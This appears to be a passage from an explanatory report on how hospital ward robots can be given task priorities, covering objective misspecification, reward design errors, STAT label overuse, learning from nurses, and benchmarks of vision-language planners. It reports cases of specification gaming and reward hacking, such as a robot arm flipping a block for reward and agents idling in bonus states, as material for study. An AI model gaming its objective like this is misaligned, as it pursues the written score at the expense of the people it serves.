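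*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A better objective would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one. Designers can easily miss one of these conditions.

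Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out how bad such an omission can get. In their model, people value L attributes of the world, but the robot's objective covers only J of them, where J is less than L. U(s) is the true utility of a state s, and a state is physically possible if C(s) ≤ 0. The main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- U and C are continuous and increase with every attribute, so more of anything is better but uses up limited resources.
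- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot pushes its own objective as high as it can go, and nobody changes that objective.
- For every utility level u, the possible states with U(s) ≥ u form a compact set, which here means a closed and bounded one. Loosely, if the robot changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.

The robot can always improve its score by taking resources from an omitted attribute and spending them on a listed one, so it stops only when the omitted attribute can't fall any further. If that attribute can fall far enough to bring true utility down to a given level, however low, the robot will eventually reach that level or go below it.

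Suppose a hospital values prompt deliveries (x) and quiet corridors (y) equally, so that U = x + y. Both start at 0, and the physical limit is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. If the objective includes only promptness, the robot ends up here:

| Lowest possible quiet | Final promptness | Final quiet | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −1 | −0.51 |
| −5 | 0.69 | −5 | −4.31 |
| −20 | 0.69 | −20 | −19.31 |

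Promptness can never rise above 0.69, but the robot keeps sacrificing quiet for ever smaller gains.

A ward robot meets only some of the assumptions. Its objective omits things that people value, and some of them, such as patients' safety, can fall a long way. But the robot can do little to improve its score on that objective. It can handle four waiting requests in 24 different orders, and by the hospital's weights the total delay ranges from 516 to 922 weighted minutes, so a bad order can add at most 406. Staff can also change the weights or switch the robot off.

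So the theorem doesn't predict disaster on a ward, but a robot that is short of time may still sacrifice whatever its objective omits, like the vase in the office.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also links the danger to the robot's abilities. It gives conditions under which almost any fixed objective that judges only outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller, for example, would probably fall over. The paper proves that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. A robot that sorts a short queue and drives along corridors is probably well within the safe range. But these results concern catastrophes, and the robot could still fail in smaller ways, such as by delivering antibiotics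 late every day.

### One number for changing circumstances

The right weight for a task can change during a shift. The danger from the spill depends on how many people walk past it. Suppose the spill's weight of 8 is right when 40 people pass per hour, and the risk is proportional to the traffic. Below about 33 people per hour, the robot should fetch the antibiotics first. At night, when two people pass per hour, the spill's weight should be 0.4, which gives it the same priority as the linen. A robot with a fixed weight of 8 would still mop before fetching the antibiotics.

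A task can also lose its value because somebody has already done it, as with the second request for an infusion pump. A duplicate antibiotic order with a weight of 20 would still go ahead of the blood sample and the linen, and the wasted 12-minute trip would add 12 × 7 = 84 weighted minutes to their delay.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources needed to get it. Sensitivity resembles the ratio of weight to duration in Smith's rule, except that it depends on the current state of the world. For example, the sensitivity of delivering antibiotics falls to zero once the patient has the dose.

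They suggest giving the robot an objective based on the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the moment, letting it work for a while, and then choosing the attributes again. They prove that this improves true utility at each step if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the objective. A ward robot is plausibly slow enough to meet the second condition. But somebody has to tell it that the corridor is empty or that the patient already has the drug, and a busy nurse may not have time.

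### Harms with no common unit

Weights also specify how much of one harm equals another, even for harms that people rarely compare. A robot might wake a patient, break an infusion pump, or open a door while someone is undressed. The pump has a price, but no hospital has agreed how many minutes of delay in delivering linen are as bad as an hour of lost sleep. Even the pump's price is a poor guide to the harm of breaking it, because losing a pump matters much more on a ward with no spares than on a ward with ten.

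Long, Long and colleagues (2018) faced this problem with humanoid robots for dismantling nuclear facilities. In simulation, NASA's Valkyrie robot had to move a book from one side of a stack to the other. It could use its left arm, use its right arm, or pass the book from one hand to the other. They ran each method ten times:

| Method | Collisions | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Left arm | 4 | 2 |
| Right arm | 2 | 3 |
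| Both arms | 0 | 0 |

Using both arms led to the fewest falls and the fewest collisions, so choosing it didn't require weighing one against the other. If the robot could use only one arm, the right would be better if a fall was less than twice as bad as a collision, and the left if it was more. Ten runs are too few to establish the true failure rates, but more runs wouldn't show how bad a fall is compared with a collision.

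Long and colleagues combined the risks of falling and colliding in a weighted sum, with more weight on falling. They acknowledge that this is too simple. A fall is worse when there are objects nearby, and a collision is worse at high speed or when it damages a camera.

They also doubt that a robot in an unfamiliar nuclear site can or should compute a severity for everything that might go wrong, and they call expecting it to do so "unreasonable, perhaps even unethical". They would have the robot tell a human operator how likely each failure is, and let the operator judge how bad it would be. Severity is easier to estimate in factories, because engineers control what is near the robot and have data on injuries from collisions with industrial arms.

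A ward is more like the nuclear site, since visitors, patients and staff keep bringing in objects that nobody has graded. But a ward usually has no operator who watches every trip. The robot could ask a nurse about an occasional unfamiliar object, but not about everything it passes.

### Weights fitted to the cases the designer imagined

A designer usually adjusts the weights until the robot behaves well in some test cases, but those tests provide no information about anything they didn't include. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes that the robot treat its weights as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret them in light of the tests.

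Their method assumes that designers tend to write weights that work well in the test environment:

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here "value" is how well the robot behaves in the tests when it uses the written weights, judged by the true weights. β is how good the designer is at choosing weights. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights.

Suppose a designer tests a robot only on dry floors, and its software gives wet floors a penalty of 0. A penalty of 5 or 50 would have produced the same behaviour in the tests. Because the tests can't rule out any of these values, the robot plans for the worst one and avoids the wet floor.

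Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated world called Lavaland. The designer's map had only dirt, grass and a target, but lava made up 5% of the terrain in the new maps. Robots that followed the weights literally often drove through the lava, while robots using inverse reward design reliably avoided it when they had a separate signal for each terrain. In a harder version, the robot had no lava signal, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still worked well if the designer had fitted the weights directly to those numbers. It did worse if the designer had first trained software to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the software sometimes labeled lava as the target.

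The main drawback is that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. It also has to include the true weights, or weights close to them, among the possibilities it considers.

Caution is also harder to define for a queue than for a map. A robot can drive around lava, but it can't avoid an unfamiliar request without delaying it. If it plans for the worst, it may have to assume that the delay would be very harmful and put the request first. Asking a person seems more sensible, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be key to the method's future.

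*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method by having designers write a separate objective for each environment. The software treats all of them as evidence about a single true objective. This reduced the designers' workload and improved the results. A hospital could similarly set separate weights for a quiet night and a busy morning, without finding one set that suits both.

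Designers often make mistakes even in tiny worlds. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people, mostly PhD students, to train a simulated creature on a small grid. All had experience with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from reward). Food was in one corner and water in another. The creature could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it could become thirsty again at any step. Its score was the number of steps out of 200 on which it wasn't hungry.

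The participants had to choose just four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the participants' choices gave the right strategy the highest total reward. When the food and water were in opposite corners, this fell to 47%. In total, 53% of participants chose rewards that failed in at least one layout.

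The usual mistake was to grade each state by how good it seemed, without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant assigned a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative rewards for the other two states. The creature's best strategy was then to stay at the water and drink forever, because it collected a small reward on most steps without having to travel to the food.

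Booth and colleagues also found overfitting, where people choose rewards that suit one learning method but work badly with others. Of the 22 participants they could assess, 15 had rejected a set of rewards that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard learning method. In a separate test of 5,196 sets of rewards, changing how much the creature valued the future gave an almost entirely different ranking of the sets. The rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

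These experiments used a single toy task, and participants had only an hour. A planner that computes the best order directly also has no learning method for the weights to overfit to. But the failures with distant food are relevant to a ward robot, because a hospital might tune its weights on a ward next to the pharmacy and then use them on one five minutes away.

### People disagree about what is critical

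A designer who wants to avoid guessing could ask people which tasks matter most. Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018), in *Does the appearance of a robot influence people's perception of task criticality?*, gave 84 people a questionnaire about 18 tasks for a home robot. They were university staff and students, or people who responded through social media, and their ages ranged from 19 to 64. Here are some of the ratings:

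| Task | Main rating | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a blood test | High | 73.8% |
| Dancing for the owner | Low | 72.6% |
| Reading out a recipe for a baby's drink | High | 58.3% |
| Reading out a recipe for dinner | Low | 59.5% |
| Giving a reminder about a job interview | High | 53.6% |
| Carrying appetizers to guests | High | 45.2% |

The most common rating for a task never had more than 74% agreement, and for nine of the 18 tasks it had less than 60%. The two recipe tasks show that people also consider the circumstances. The robot does the same thing in both, but a mistake with a baby's drink could do more harm.

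The participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how much different factors make a task critical. Doing the task safely averaged 4.60, doing it correctly 4.20, and doing it on time only 3.30. If these ratings are right, a weight per minute of delay leaves out much of what people mean by "critical". However, the questionnaire's example of bad timing was vacuuming while someone watches television, and its example of safety was avoiding injuries and breakages. The scores might have been closer if the example of bad timing had been giving someone medicine late.

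Chanseau and colleagues deliberately left "criticality" undefined, so some of the disagreement may be about the word itself. Hospital staff, who share training and protocols, might agree more about their tasks than the public does about housework. But averaging people's weights doesn't resolve a real disagreement. If half the staff would give a task a weight of 10 and the other half 1, the average of 5.5 matches nobody's view.

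### When too many requests become urgent

Hospital staff use a coarse priority label for tests, scans and drugs, marking urgent orders "STAT", meaning immediately. *Development and evaluation of an intelligent centralized transportation dispatching information system* describes software at a large hospital that automatically gives emergency orders the highest weight. A robot working under such a system depends on staff using the label carefully.

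There is good evidence that STAT labels often don't reflect medical urgency. *The assessment of stat laboratory test ordering practice* (2014) covers 772,734 inpatient laboratory tests at Beth Israel Medical Center, of which 45.2% were ordered STAT. The share ranged from 6.9% to 49.1% among first-year residents in medicine and from 69% to 97.1% among those in surgery. Sicker patients on some rotations could explain part of this variation, but staff also use the label for convenience or to speed up a discharge.

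At Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, 60% of MRI orders were eventually labeled STAT. Anna Trofimova, a radiology resident who studied these orders, said senior doctors taught junior ones to use the label whenever they wanted a scan quickly. According to Radiology Business' *RSNA 2017* (2017), only 4% of the 97 staff surveyed knew that a STAT scan was supposed to start within 30 minutes. STAT brain scans took 23.4 hours on average, compared with 15.5 hours for routine ones.

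Overuse alone can't easily explain why the STAT scans were slower. If STAT orders always go first, having too many of them can remove their advantage but shouldn't make them slower than routine ones. Perhaps the STAT patients were harder to scan, or technologists had stopped trusting the label.

Cobham's formula, which gives the average waits under a strict order, shows why staff are tempted. Suppose the robot is busy 90% of the time, and staff mark more and more of the work as critical:

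| Share of the robot's time spent on critical work | Critical wait | Routine wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 20 |
| 80% | 5 | 50 |

The waits are in multiples of W₀, the average time until the robot finishes its current task. A routine request waits ten times as long as a critical one in every row, so staff have a strong reason to upgrade their own requests. If they upgrade everything, every request waits 10W₀, as it would without labels.

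Overusing the label also makes its weight wrong. Suppose the 10% of requests that are urgent deserve a weight of 20 and the rest deserve a weight of 1. If staff label only the urgent requests, the designer's weight of 20 is right. But if staff learn that labelled requests get priority and start labelling 45% of requests, including all the urgent ones, the average labelled request deserves a weight of only about 5.

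A high share of urgent orders doesn't prove overuse, though. Cui, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Decreasing Inappropriate STAT Image Ordering*, found that 51% of 3,345 CT scan orders were STAT, but in a preliminary review of 227 of them, they judged only 6% inappropriate. Many hospital patients are urgent cases. But doctors lack an agreed standard for when a STAT test is appropriate, so other reviewers might have reached a different figure.

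Several hospitals have reduced the use of the STAT label. *Curbing Inappropriate Usage of STAT Imaging at a Large Academic Medical Center* (Harvey, Alkasab and colleagues, 2015) reports that a new policy cut STAT orders from 22.1% to 5.4% of inpatient scans within a year. The median time to a scan also fell, by an average of 104 minutes across scan types. Tampa General Hospital made doctors confirm the priority they had selected and added an "ASAP" class for urgent cases that weren't emergencies. *Stat! Improving Image Order Priority and Order-to-Completion Time* (McIntosh, Vander Werf and colleagues) reports that STAT orders there fell by 58.5% within a month.

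At Beth Israel, supervisors spoke to the staff who ordered the most STAT tests. The average share of their tests ordered as STAT then fell from 71.2% to 55.5%, compared with a fall of 4.5 percentage points among other heavy users who received no feedback. The study wasn't randomised, and it didn't check whether any patients came to harm because a doctor avoided the STAT label.

Another option is to make the STAT label unnecessary. In an article from Jagwire, Augusta University's news site, laboratory staff argue that hospitals should speed up all tests, and that their own tests are already fast enough that nobody needs STAT. At Grady, only 16% of the staff surveyed said they would still order a STAT scan if they could be sure of a routine one within 24 hours. A hospital whose robots have plenty of spare time could make a similar promise about deliveries, but a robot that is busy 90% of the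 time probably couldn't keep it.

### Errors that don't change the order

Many errors in the weights have no effect on what the robot does. The linen would still go last if its weight were anything below 10, instead of 1. Inverse reward design depends on a similar fact, that very different weights can produce the same behaviour in the tests. If a wrong weight does swap two tasks, the swap may do little harm because their ratios were already close.

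This is a good reply to anyone who thinks weights must be exact to be useful. It works best when the task list is complete and each weight is roughly right. It doesn't help when the objective leaves out a fallen patient, or when the weight for a spill is twenty times too high at night.

Small errors can also have large effects when a robot earns reward for a step towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that usually has to wait a long time before it can pass through an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point, to reach a valuable goal. If the wait averages 100 steps and the goal is worth 100 points, repeating this cycle earns about 1 point per step. If a designer gives the intermediate state 5 points because it leads to the goal, the agent does best by the written objective if it stays there forever. It then earns 5 points per step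 by the written objective but loses 1 point per step by the true objective.

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. An AI player trained on human judgements of short clips stopped at the top of the ladder. A ward robot that earned points for waiting at the pharmacy hatch, because deliveries start there, might also stay put. Changing the size of the bonus wouldn't necessarily help. In the example with the 100-point goal, the agent would still stay in the intermediate state if the bonus were 4 points, or even 2.

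## Can a robot learn what matters from people or from a general-purpose AI model?

A robot could learn to rank tasks by watching charge nurses, who rank competing requests without writing down a weight for any of them. The hospital would then no longer have to state how many minutes of late linen equal one minute of late antibiotics. The robot could also consult a general-purpose AI model, trained on plenty of text about sepsis and wet floors but nothing about this particular ward. Either source could adapt to circumstances better than fixed weights do, but it could also be wrong, or give a good answer that the robot fails to act on.

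### Copying an expert's choices

*Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for learning to schedule tasks from experts. Experts can usually name the features they consider, such as deadlines and travel times, but find it much harder to explain how they combine them. The method therefore asks experts only for the features, and learns how they combine them by comparing each task an expert chose with the tasks the expert passed over.

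Suppose a nurse has the four requests from the ward example and sends the robot to mop the spill first. The software compares the spill with the antibiotics, the blood sample and the linen. In each comparison, it subtracts the other task's features from the spill's and labels the result "preferred". It then subtracts the other way round and labels that result "not preferred", so one choice gives six training examples. The choice doesn't show whether the nurse would take the sample before the linen, so the software creates no example for that pair.

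After enough choices, a standard learning program can predict which of any two tasks the expert would do first. To pick from a queue, it compares every task with every other and takes the one that wins most often:

next task = the task i with the largest Σⱼ f(i, j)

Here f(i, j) is 1 if the program predicts that the expert would prefer task i to task j, and 0 if not. A second program learns from the moments when the expert started nothing, and decides whether to begin the chosen task or wait. In principle, a robot could learn this way to delay a long linen run when a request for antibiotics is likely.

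Facts about the whole ward, such as how many people an hour walk down the corridor, are the same for every task, so they cancel out when the software subtracts one task's values from another's. The software therefore adds these facts to each comparison unchanged. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, can then learn to put the spill first when the corridor is busy and the antibiotics first at night, which a fixed weight of 8 for the spill can't do.

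Gombolay and colleagues first tested the method on simulated problems with two workers and 20 tasks. An artificial expert switched between three rules, depending on whether travel, shared equipment or deadlines caused the most delay. After 15 demonstrations, the software chose the same task as the expert up to 95% of the time. It still learned the expert's approach well when up to 20% of the demonstrated choices were wrong.

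That tolerance is useful, since nurses make mistakes too, but it covers only scattered errors that cancel out over many examples, not errors that all the experts share. If every nurse leaves the linen until the evening while patients wait for clean beds, the software will learn to do the same.

The software also learns which task comes first, but not how much more it matters. It can't work out whether driving more slowly is worth three extra minutes, because that requires an estimate of the harm, not just a ranking. In a simulated naval defence problem, Gombolay and colleagues gave the learned schedule to an optimiser as a starting point. The combination found much better solutions than human experts did, and found them up to 9.5 times faster than the optimiser alone. But an optimiser needs a written objective, so a hospital that wanted this improvement would still have to choose weights.

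### The labour-ward study

In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (2018), Gombolay, Yang and colleagues tried the method with hospital staff. On a labour ward, a "resource nurse" assigns each patient a nurse and a room. A busy ward might have 10 nurses, 20 rooms and 20 patients. Nobody knew exactly what objective the resource nurses were pursuing. Seven of them played a detailed simulation of the ward for two and a half hours in total, which gave the software just over 3,000 decisions to learn from.

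Another 24 nurses and doctors then each played four ten-minute rounds of the simulation. They received spoken advice from a small humanoid robot in some rounds and from a computer in others. Good advice was the option the software ranked highest. Bad advice was the option it ranked lowest, sometimes after the researchers had removed the impossible ones. Bad advice might, for instance, be to send a new patient to an occupied room, or to a nurse who was already looking after others when a colleague was free.

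| Adviser | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 188 of 208 (90%) | 26 of 204 (13%) |
| Computer | 176 of 203 (87%) | 21 of 214 (10%) |

A couple of hours of demonstrations were enough for the software to make suggestions that professionals usually accepted, which is a good result for a problem with so many possible assignments. But as Gombolay and colleagues point out, a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the advice was good. They had obstetric staff review what the software had learned, but didn't measure whether the simulated patients did better when staff followed its advice.

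The bad advice was also unusually easy to recognize. A robot in real use would more often make plausible suggestions that are slightly wrong, and staff might accept those more readily than a suggestion to use an occupied room. Participants answered an average of about two seconds after the advice ended, which left little time to look for a subtle mistake. Earlier good advice may also have made them less careful. Judging from the published rates, participants whose advice turned bad after two good rounds accepted 16 of 100 bad suggestions in the next round and 8 of 107 in the round after that.

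The 90% figure also means that staff turned down about one in ten of the robot's best suggestions. If they were right to do so, a robot that acted without waiting for approval would have made a poor decision in each of those cases.

The team then took the robot to a real labour ward for three hours. It read the handwritten whiteboard that listed patients, rooms and nurses, and a person confirmed what it had read. Three staff members asked it ten questions, such as where to move a patient. The robot understood and replied to seven, and the other three exchanges failed because of background noise. It gave advice but didn't move anything. The demonstration showed one way for a robot to get information that isn't in its queue. For example, it might learn from a whiteboard that somebody is waiting for the bed that needs clean linen.

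### When the experts disagree

Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, note that hospital wards often run completely differently, yet effectively, from one shift to the next. Software that learns from good nurses, or other experts, as if they were one person can make a choice that none of them would make. In the paper's example of a car learning to overtake, some drivers pass on the left and others on the right, and averaging the two would send the car straight into the one ahead.

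Something similar could happen in a robot's task queue. Suppose one nurse has the robot finish the east side of the ward before the west, and another does the reverse. Software trained on both nurses' choices would rate the two sides equally. If it broke ties at random, the robot might keep crossing the ward between errands.

To avoid this, Paleja and colleagues give each expert a short list of numbers that describes their personal style, while the software learns everything else from all the experts together. For a new expert, the software starts from the average style and adjusts after each decision that expert makes. It correctly predicted 88% of decisions in a planning task with real-world data. They can also convert the trained model into a simple decision tree, which people in a user study found easier to use and quicker to check than a neural network. A nurse could read the tree and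 spot that it always leaves the linen until last.

A robot that matches each nurse's style still can't tell whose style is better for patients, and matching the majority doesn't solve this. In the survey of household tasks described earlier, no rating had more than 74% support, so a robot that always agreed with the majority would still contradict at least a quarter of the participants on every task. At a hospital where staff mark 45% of laboratory tests as urgent, software could learn to predict those labels very accurately, but it would then reproduce the overuse.

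### From choices back to weights

A robot can also try to infer the weights behind a person's choices, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the robot knows that delivering antibiotics has a weight of 20 and takes 12 minutes, and that the nurse follows Smith's rule of doing the task with the highest ratio of weight to duration first. On Monday, mopping a spill would take 4 minutes, and she has the robot mop first, so the spill's weight must be above 20 × 4/12, or about 6.7. On Tuesday, a similar spill would take 5 minutes to mop, and she sends the robot for the antibiotics first, so the weight must be below 20 × 5/12, or about 8.3.

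Two choices have narrowed the weight to between 6.7 and 8.3. The robot can now apply a weight in that range to queues that nobody has demonstrated, such as one with a 10-minute spill. Copying the nurse's choices, by contrast, works best when new queues resemble the old ones.

The disadvantage is that the robot needs a model of how people turn goals into choices, and the model may be wrong. Suppose it assumes that the nurse always does the task with the highest weight first, however long it takes. In the four-request example, this assumption and Smith's rule predict nearly the same order, with only the spill and the antibiotics swapped. But when the robot sees her choose the spill on Monday, the assumption leads it to conclude that the spill's weight is above 20. If the true weight is 8, the estimate is more than 2.5 times the true weight. A planner that uses this estimate in Smith's rule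 would schedule a 10-minute spill before the antibiotics, although with the correct weight the spill should come after even the blood sample.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate analysed this problem mathematically in 2024 and found that a very mild error in the model of human behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred goal, including with the models that researchers use most. It doesn't always do so, and a wrong weight often leaves the order of tasks unchanged. But the robot can't tell from the nurse's choices alone whether its own error is harmless. Tuesday's choice would have revealed that the model was wrong here, because a nurse who gave the spill a weight above 20 and ignored durations would have mopped first again, and this nurse didn't.

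### What a room reveals

The way people arrange a room is also evidence of their preferences. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed that a robot could learn from this evidence before anyone gives it a demonstration. For each possible set of preferences, the robot works out what people with those preferences would probably have done before it arrived, then estimates how likely they were to leave the room as it is now.

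Suppose the vase in the office stands on the shortest route across the room, and that people would break it on half of their crossings if they didn't care about vases, but on only 1% if they did. After one crossing, the vase is about twice as likely to be intact if people care (0.99 against 0.5). After ten crossings, it is over 900 times as likely (0.99¹⁰ against 0.5¹⁰). If the robot initially gave the two possibilities equal probability and finds the vase intact after ten crossings, it should raise the probability that people want it intact to about 99.9%, even if nobody listed vases as something to protect.

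This works only where carelessness would have left visible evidence. A vase in a corner that nobody walks past would be intact whether or not anyone cared about it, so the robot learns nothing from it. The robot also needs to know what people could have done differently. If staff left an infusion pump in the corridor because they had no time to put it away, a robot that assumes they had plenty of time would conclude that they want it there.

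The state of a room is even weaker evidence of which tasks are urgent. A pile of linen and an empty sample rack at the end of a shift might mean that staff deal with samples first, or that few samples came in. To tell which, the robot would need a record of when each request arrived and when somebody dealt with it, and it could then learn directly from staff's choices in that record.

### Corrections the robot misunderstands

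Staff can also correct a robot. Suppose a nurse moves the linen to the front of the queue because a patient in the emergency department is waiting for the bed. The robot's model contains weights for types of task but nothing about who needs a bed, so it can fit the correction only by raising the weight of linen. The spill has a ratio of 2, so a 10-minute linen run needs a weight above 20 to go ahead of it. With that weight, the robot delivers ordinary linen before the antibiotics the next day.

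Andreea Bobu and colleagues studied this kind of mistake in 2018, using a robot arm that people could push to correct its movements. If a robot attributes every push to a concern it already knows, it will learn the wrong lesson when the person pushed for a reason missing from its objective. Their robot estimates how well its known concerns explain each push. If none explains it well, the robot treats the push as weak evidence and changes its objective only slightly.

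On the ward, this would keep one odd correction from overturning months of ordinary linen runs. But the nurse would have to make the same correction next time, because the robot still hasn't learned that beds matter. A wrong explanation can also fit well by coincidence. If the emergency department happened to fill up on Mondays, a robot that tracked the day of the week could learn that linen is urgent on Mondays. It would be confident in that rule, but the rule would fail in any week when the rush came on a Tuesday.

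### Recognising a value without acting on it

General-purpose models might fill some of these gaps, since they have some knowledge of beds, sleep and embarrassment without anyone having to list them. Many household robots now plan with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. *ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten such models on household scenes in which people's values conflict. In one scene, a woman crouches against a hallway wall, crying, with water on the floor. The robot can make the floor safe or comfort her.

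The test has 8,707 computer-generated scenes, with about seven possible actions in each. Language models wrote the scenes and the imagined reactions of the people affected, and labeled each action with the value it served, such as safety, privacy or efficiency. Two of the researchers checked samples of about 100 at each stage, and one of them reviewed every image that passed the automatic checks.

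When the models could choose freely, they tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. This reveals their preferences but not whether those preferences are right, because the scenes deliberately have no correct answer. Han and colleagues then told each model which value to put first. An answer counted as correct if the chosen action served that value. Here are three of the ten models:

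| Model | Requested value matches the model's usual choice | Requested value conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 79.7% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.8% | 18.5% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 71.8% | 13.4% |
| Choosing at random | About 35% | About 20% |

These three include the best and worst of the ten in the right-hand column. When the instruction conflicted with what a model would have done without it, the model followed it about as often as if it had chosen actions at random.

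Han and colleagues separately tested whether the models understood which action served which value. When a model had identified the value correctly, it still chose the right action only 16% to 29% of the time, so misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the wrong choices. Knowing what an action is for and choosing it when told to are evidently different abilities, and each needs its own test. A hospital that told a robot running such a model to put privacy first on a ward might find that it could explain the policy but still opened the door on someone undressing.

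More specific instructions helped somewhat. When the researchers replaced a broad label with a description of the particular concern in the scene, the models' scores in these conflicts rose to between 16% and 31%. Training on other scenes from the collection helped far more, raising the Qwen model's score from 18% to 78%. On a separate test of written answers, its score rose only from 48% to 53.5%, so much of what it learned may be specific to this kind of scene.

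Most of the ten models are also small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Han and colleagues left out large general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so the results don't show how well a robot with a stronger model would follow instructions.

### A model that reads and a solver that plans

Larger models do better in *HygieneRoboBench* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), although it instead tests whether planners can finish 624 household tasks without spreading contamination. In one task, the robot's left gripper touches a dirty tray and then a spoon. Washing the left gripper doesn't clean the spoon, so when the right gripper touches the spoon later, that gripper becomes dirty too. The robot then has to wash or replace the right gripper's contact pad before it handles any fruit.

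Each planner receives a written record of everything the robot has touched and the rules for how contamination spreads. It also receives the user's priorities, a strict ranking of resources to save, such as water, replacement parts and time. A user who cares most about saving water would want the robot to use a new pad, while one who cares most about saving parts would want it to wash the old one. These priorities determine how the robot does a task, not which task it does first.

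A separate program replays each plan to check whether it is safe and the best possible under the user's priorities. In 20 of the tasks, no safe plan exists, so the right answer is to refuse.

| Planner | Safe result | Safe and lowest cost | Invalid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene-NSP | 94.4% | 90.4% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90.7% | 75.0% | 48 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.7% | 86.1% | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 78.5% | 76.9% | 108 |
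| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 57.2% | 163 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 46.6% | 37.0% | 194 |
| Rule-SAT | 30.9% | 30.0% | 4 |

An invalid plan breaks a hygiene rule or some other condition of the task. In one case, DeepSeek's model put the leftovers where the user wanted them but held a protected food container with a gripper that had picked up peanut residue from a shared handle. A check of only the leftovers' final location would have passed that plan. Even Gemini's 44 invalid plans amount to 7% of tasks. At that rate, if errors were independent, a robot would have about an even chance of producing at least one invalid plan in ten such tasks.

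In the best planner, the researchers' own Hygiene-NSP, GPT-5.6-Sol reads the request and identifies the goals and objects. Ordinary software then replays the record to work out what is contaminated, and a solver searches for the most efficient safe plan. When GPT-5.6-Sol wrote whole plans by itself, it failed on 134 tasks, 108 of them with an invalid plan. With the solver, there were 35 failures, and in all of them the planner either wrongly classified the task as impossible or returned no plan. In a kitchen, and probably on a ward as well, returning no plan is much better than returning an invalid one.

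The solver isn't enough by itself either. Rule-SAT uses the same solver but interprets requests with fixed rules instead of a language model, and it produced no plan for about two-thirds of the tasks. Understanding the request and planning the work seem to need different tools. But the comparison favours Hygiene-NSP, because its solver works directly with the hygiene rules that the checker applies. In a real kitchen, the rules could be wrong or incomplete, and Chen and colleagues haven't yet tried any of the planners on a physical robot.

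The results for user priorities are more encouraging than those of Han and colleagues. In each of 25 pairs, the tasks differed only in the user's priorities, which changed which plan was better. Gemini's model found the best plan for both users in 23 pairs, GPT-5.6-Sol in 20, and GPT-5.6-Luna in only 7. So some general-purpose models can follow a stated order of priorities quite reliably when they also receive the cost of each action. However, choosing between washing and replacing a pad involves arithmetic with known figures, while there is no common unit for comparing comforting someone with mopping the floor.

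Chen and colleagues also compared 180 pairs of tasks. The scene was physically the same in both tasks of a pair, but the robot had touched different things beforehand, so the best plan was different. DeepSeek's model was safe on both tasks in 162 pairs but found the best plan for both in only 118. A ward robot that has just carried waste may likewise look exactly like one that has just carried linen, so its planner needs a record of past errands as well as an image.

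### Conflicts with people, and emergencies

People also get in a robot's way. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to put an apple in a sink where somebody is washing their hands. The robot could wait, find another sink, ask its user what to do, or ask the person to move. The *COMMET* system first has to notice the conflict and then choose the response its user would prefer.

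To detect a conflict, it compares the current scene, task and speech with stored examples. If no example is similar enough, it passes the scene to a vision-language model that the researchers trained on such conflicts. The larger version classified 87.3% of test cases correctly, compared with 73.6% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. For cases with a real conflict, the figures were 77.2% and 50.0%. The stored examples cut the average time from 2.0 to 1.8 seconds but did not change the trained model's accuracy.

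To guide the choice of response, the user picks a solution for each of 20 sample conflicts and gives each conflict an "emergency level" from one to three. GPT-4o then summarises the user's preferences and picks a response to the new conflict. Li and colleagues built a way for users to rate these choices but report no score for them, so there is no evidence yet that the choices match what users want.

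The emergency level records how urgent the situation feels to the user, not how dangerous it is. When the level is high, the robot is meant to proceed with that user's task. If the user is in a hurry, the robot may ask the person at the sink to leave, even if that person is rinsing a burn. On a ward, this would tempt users in the same way as the STAT label.

None of these three tests measures whether a robot would drop a chore for a real emergency. Han and colleagues told the models that wrote their scenes to avoid scenes with an obvious safety need, because those would have had a clear right answer. The written cases for *CIRRA*, the interruption system described earlier, come closer to measuring this, and *CIRRA*'s decision differed from the expected one in about a quarter of them.

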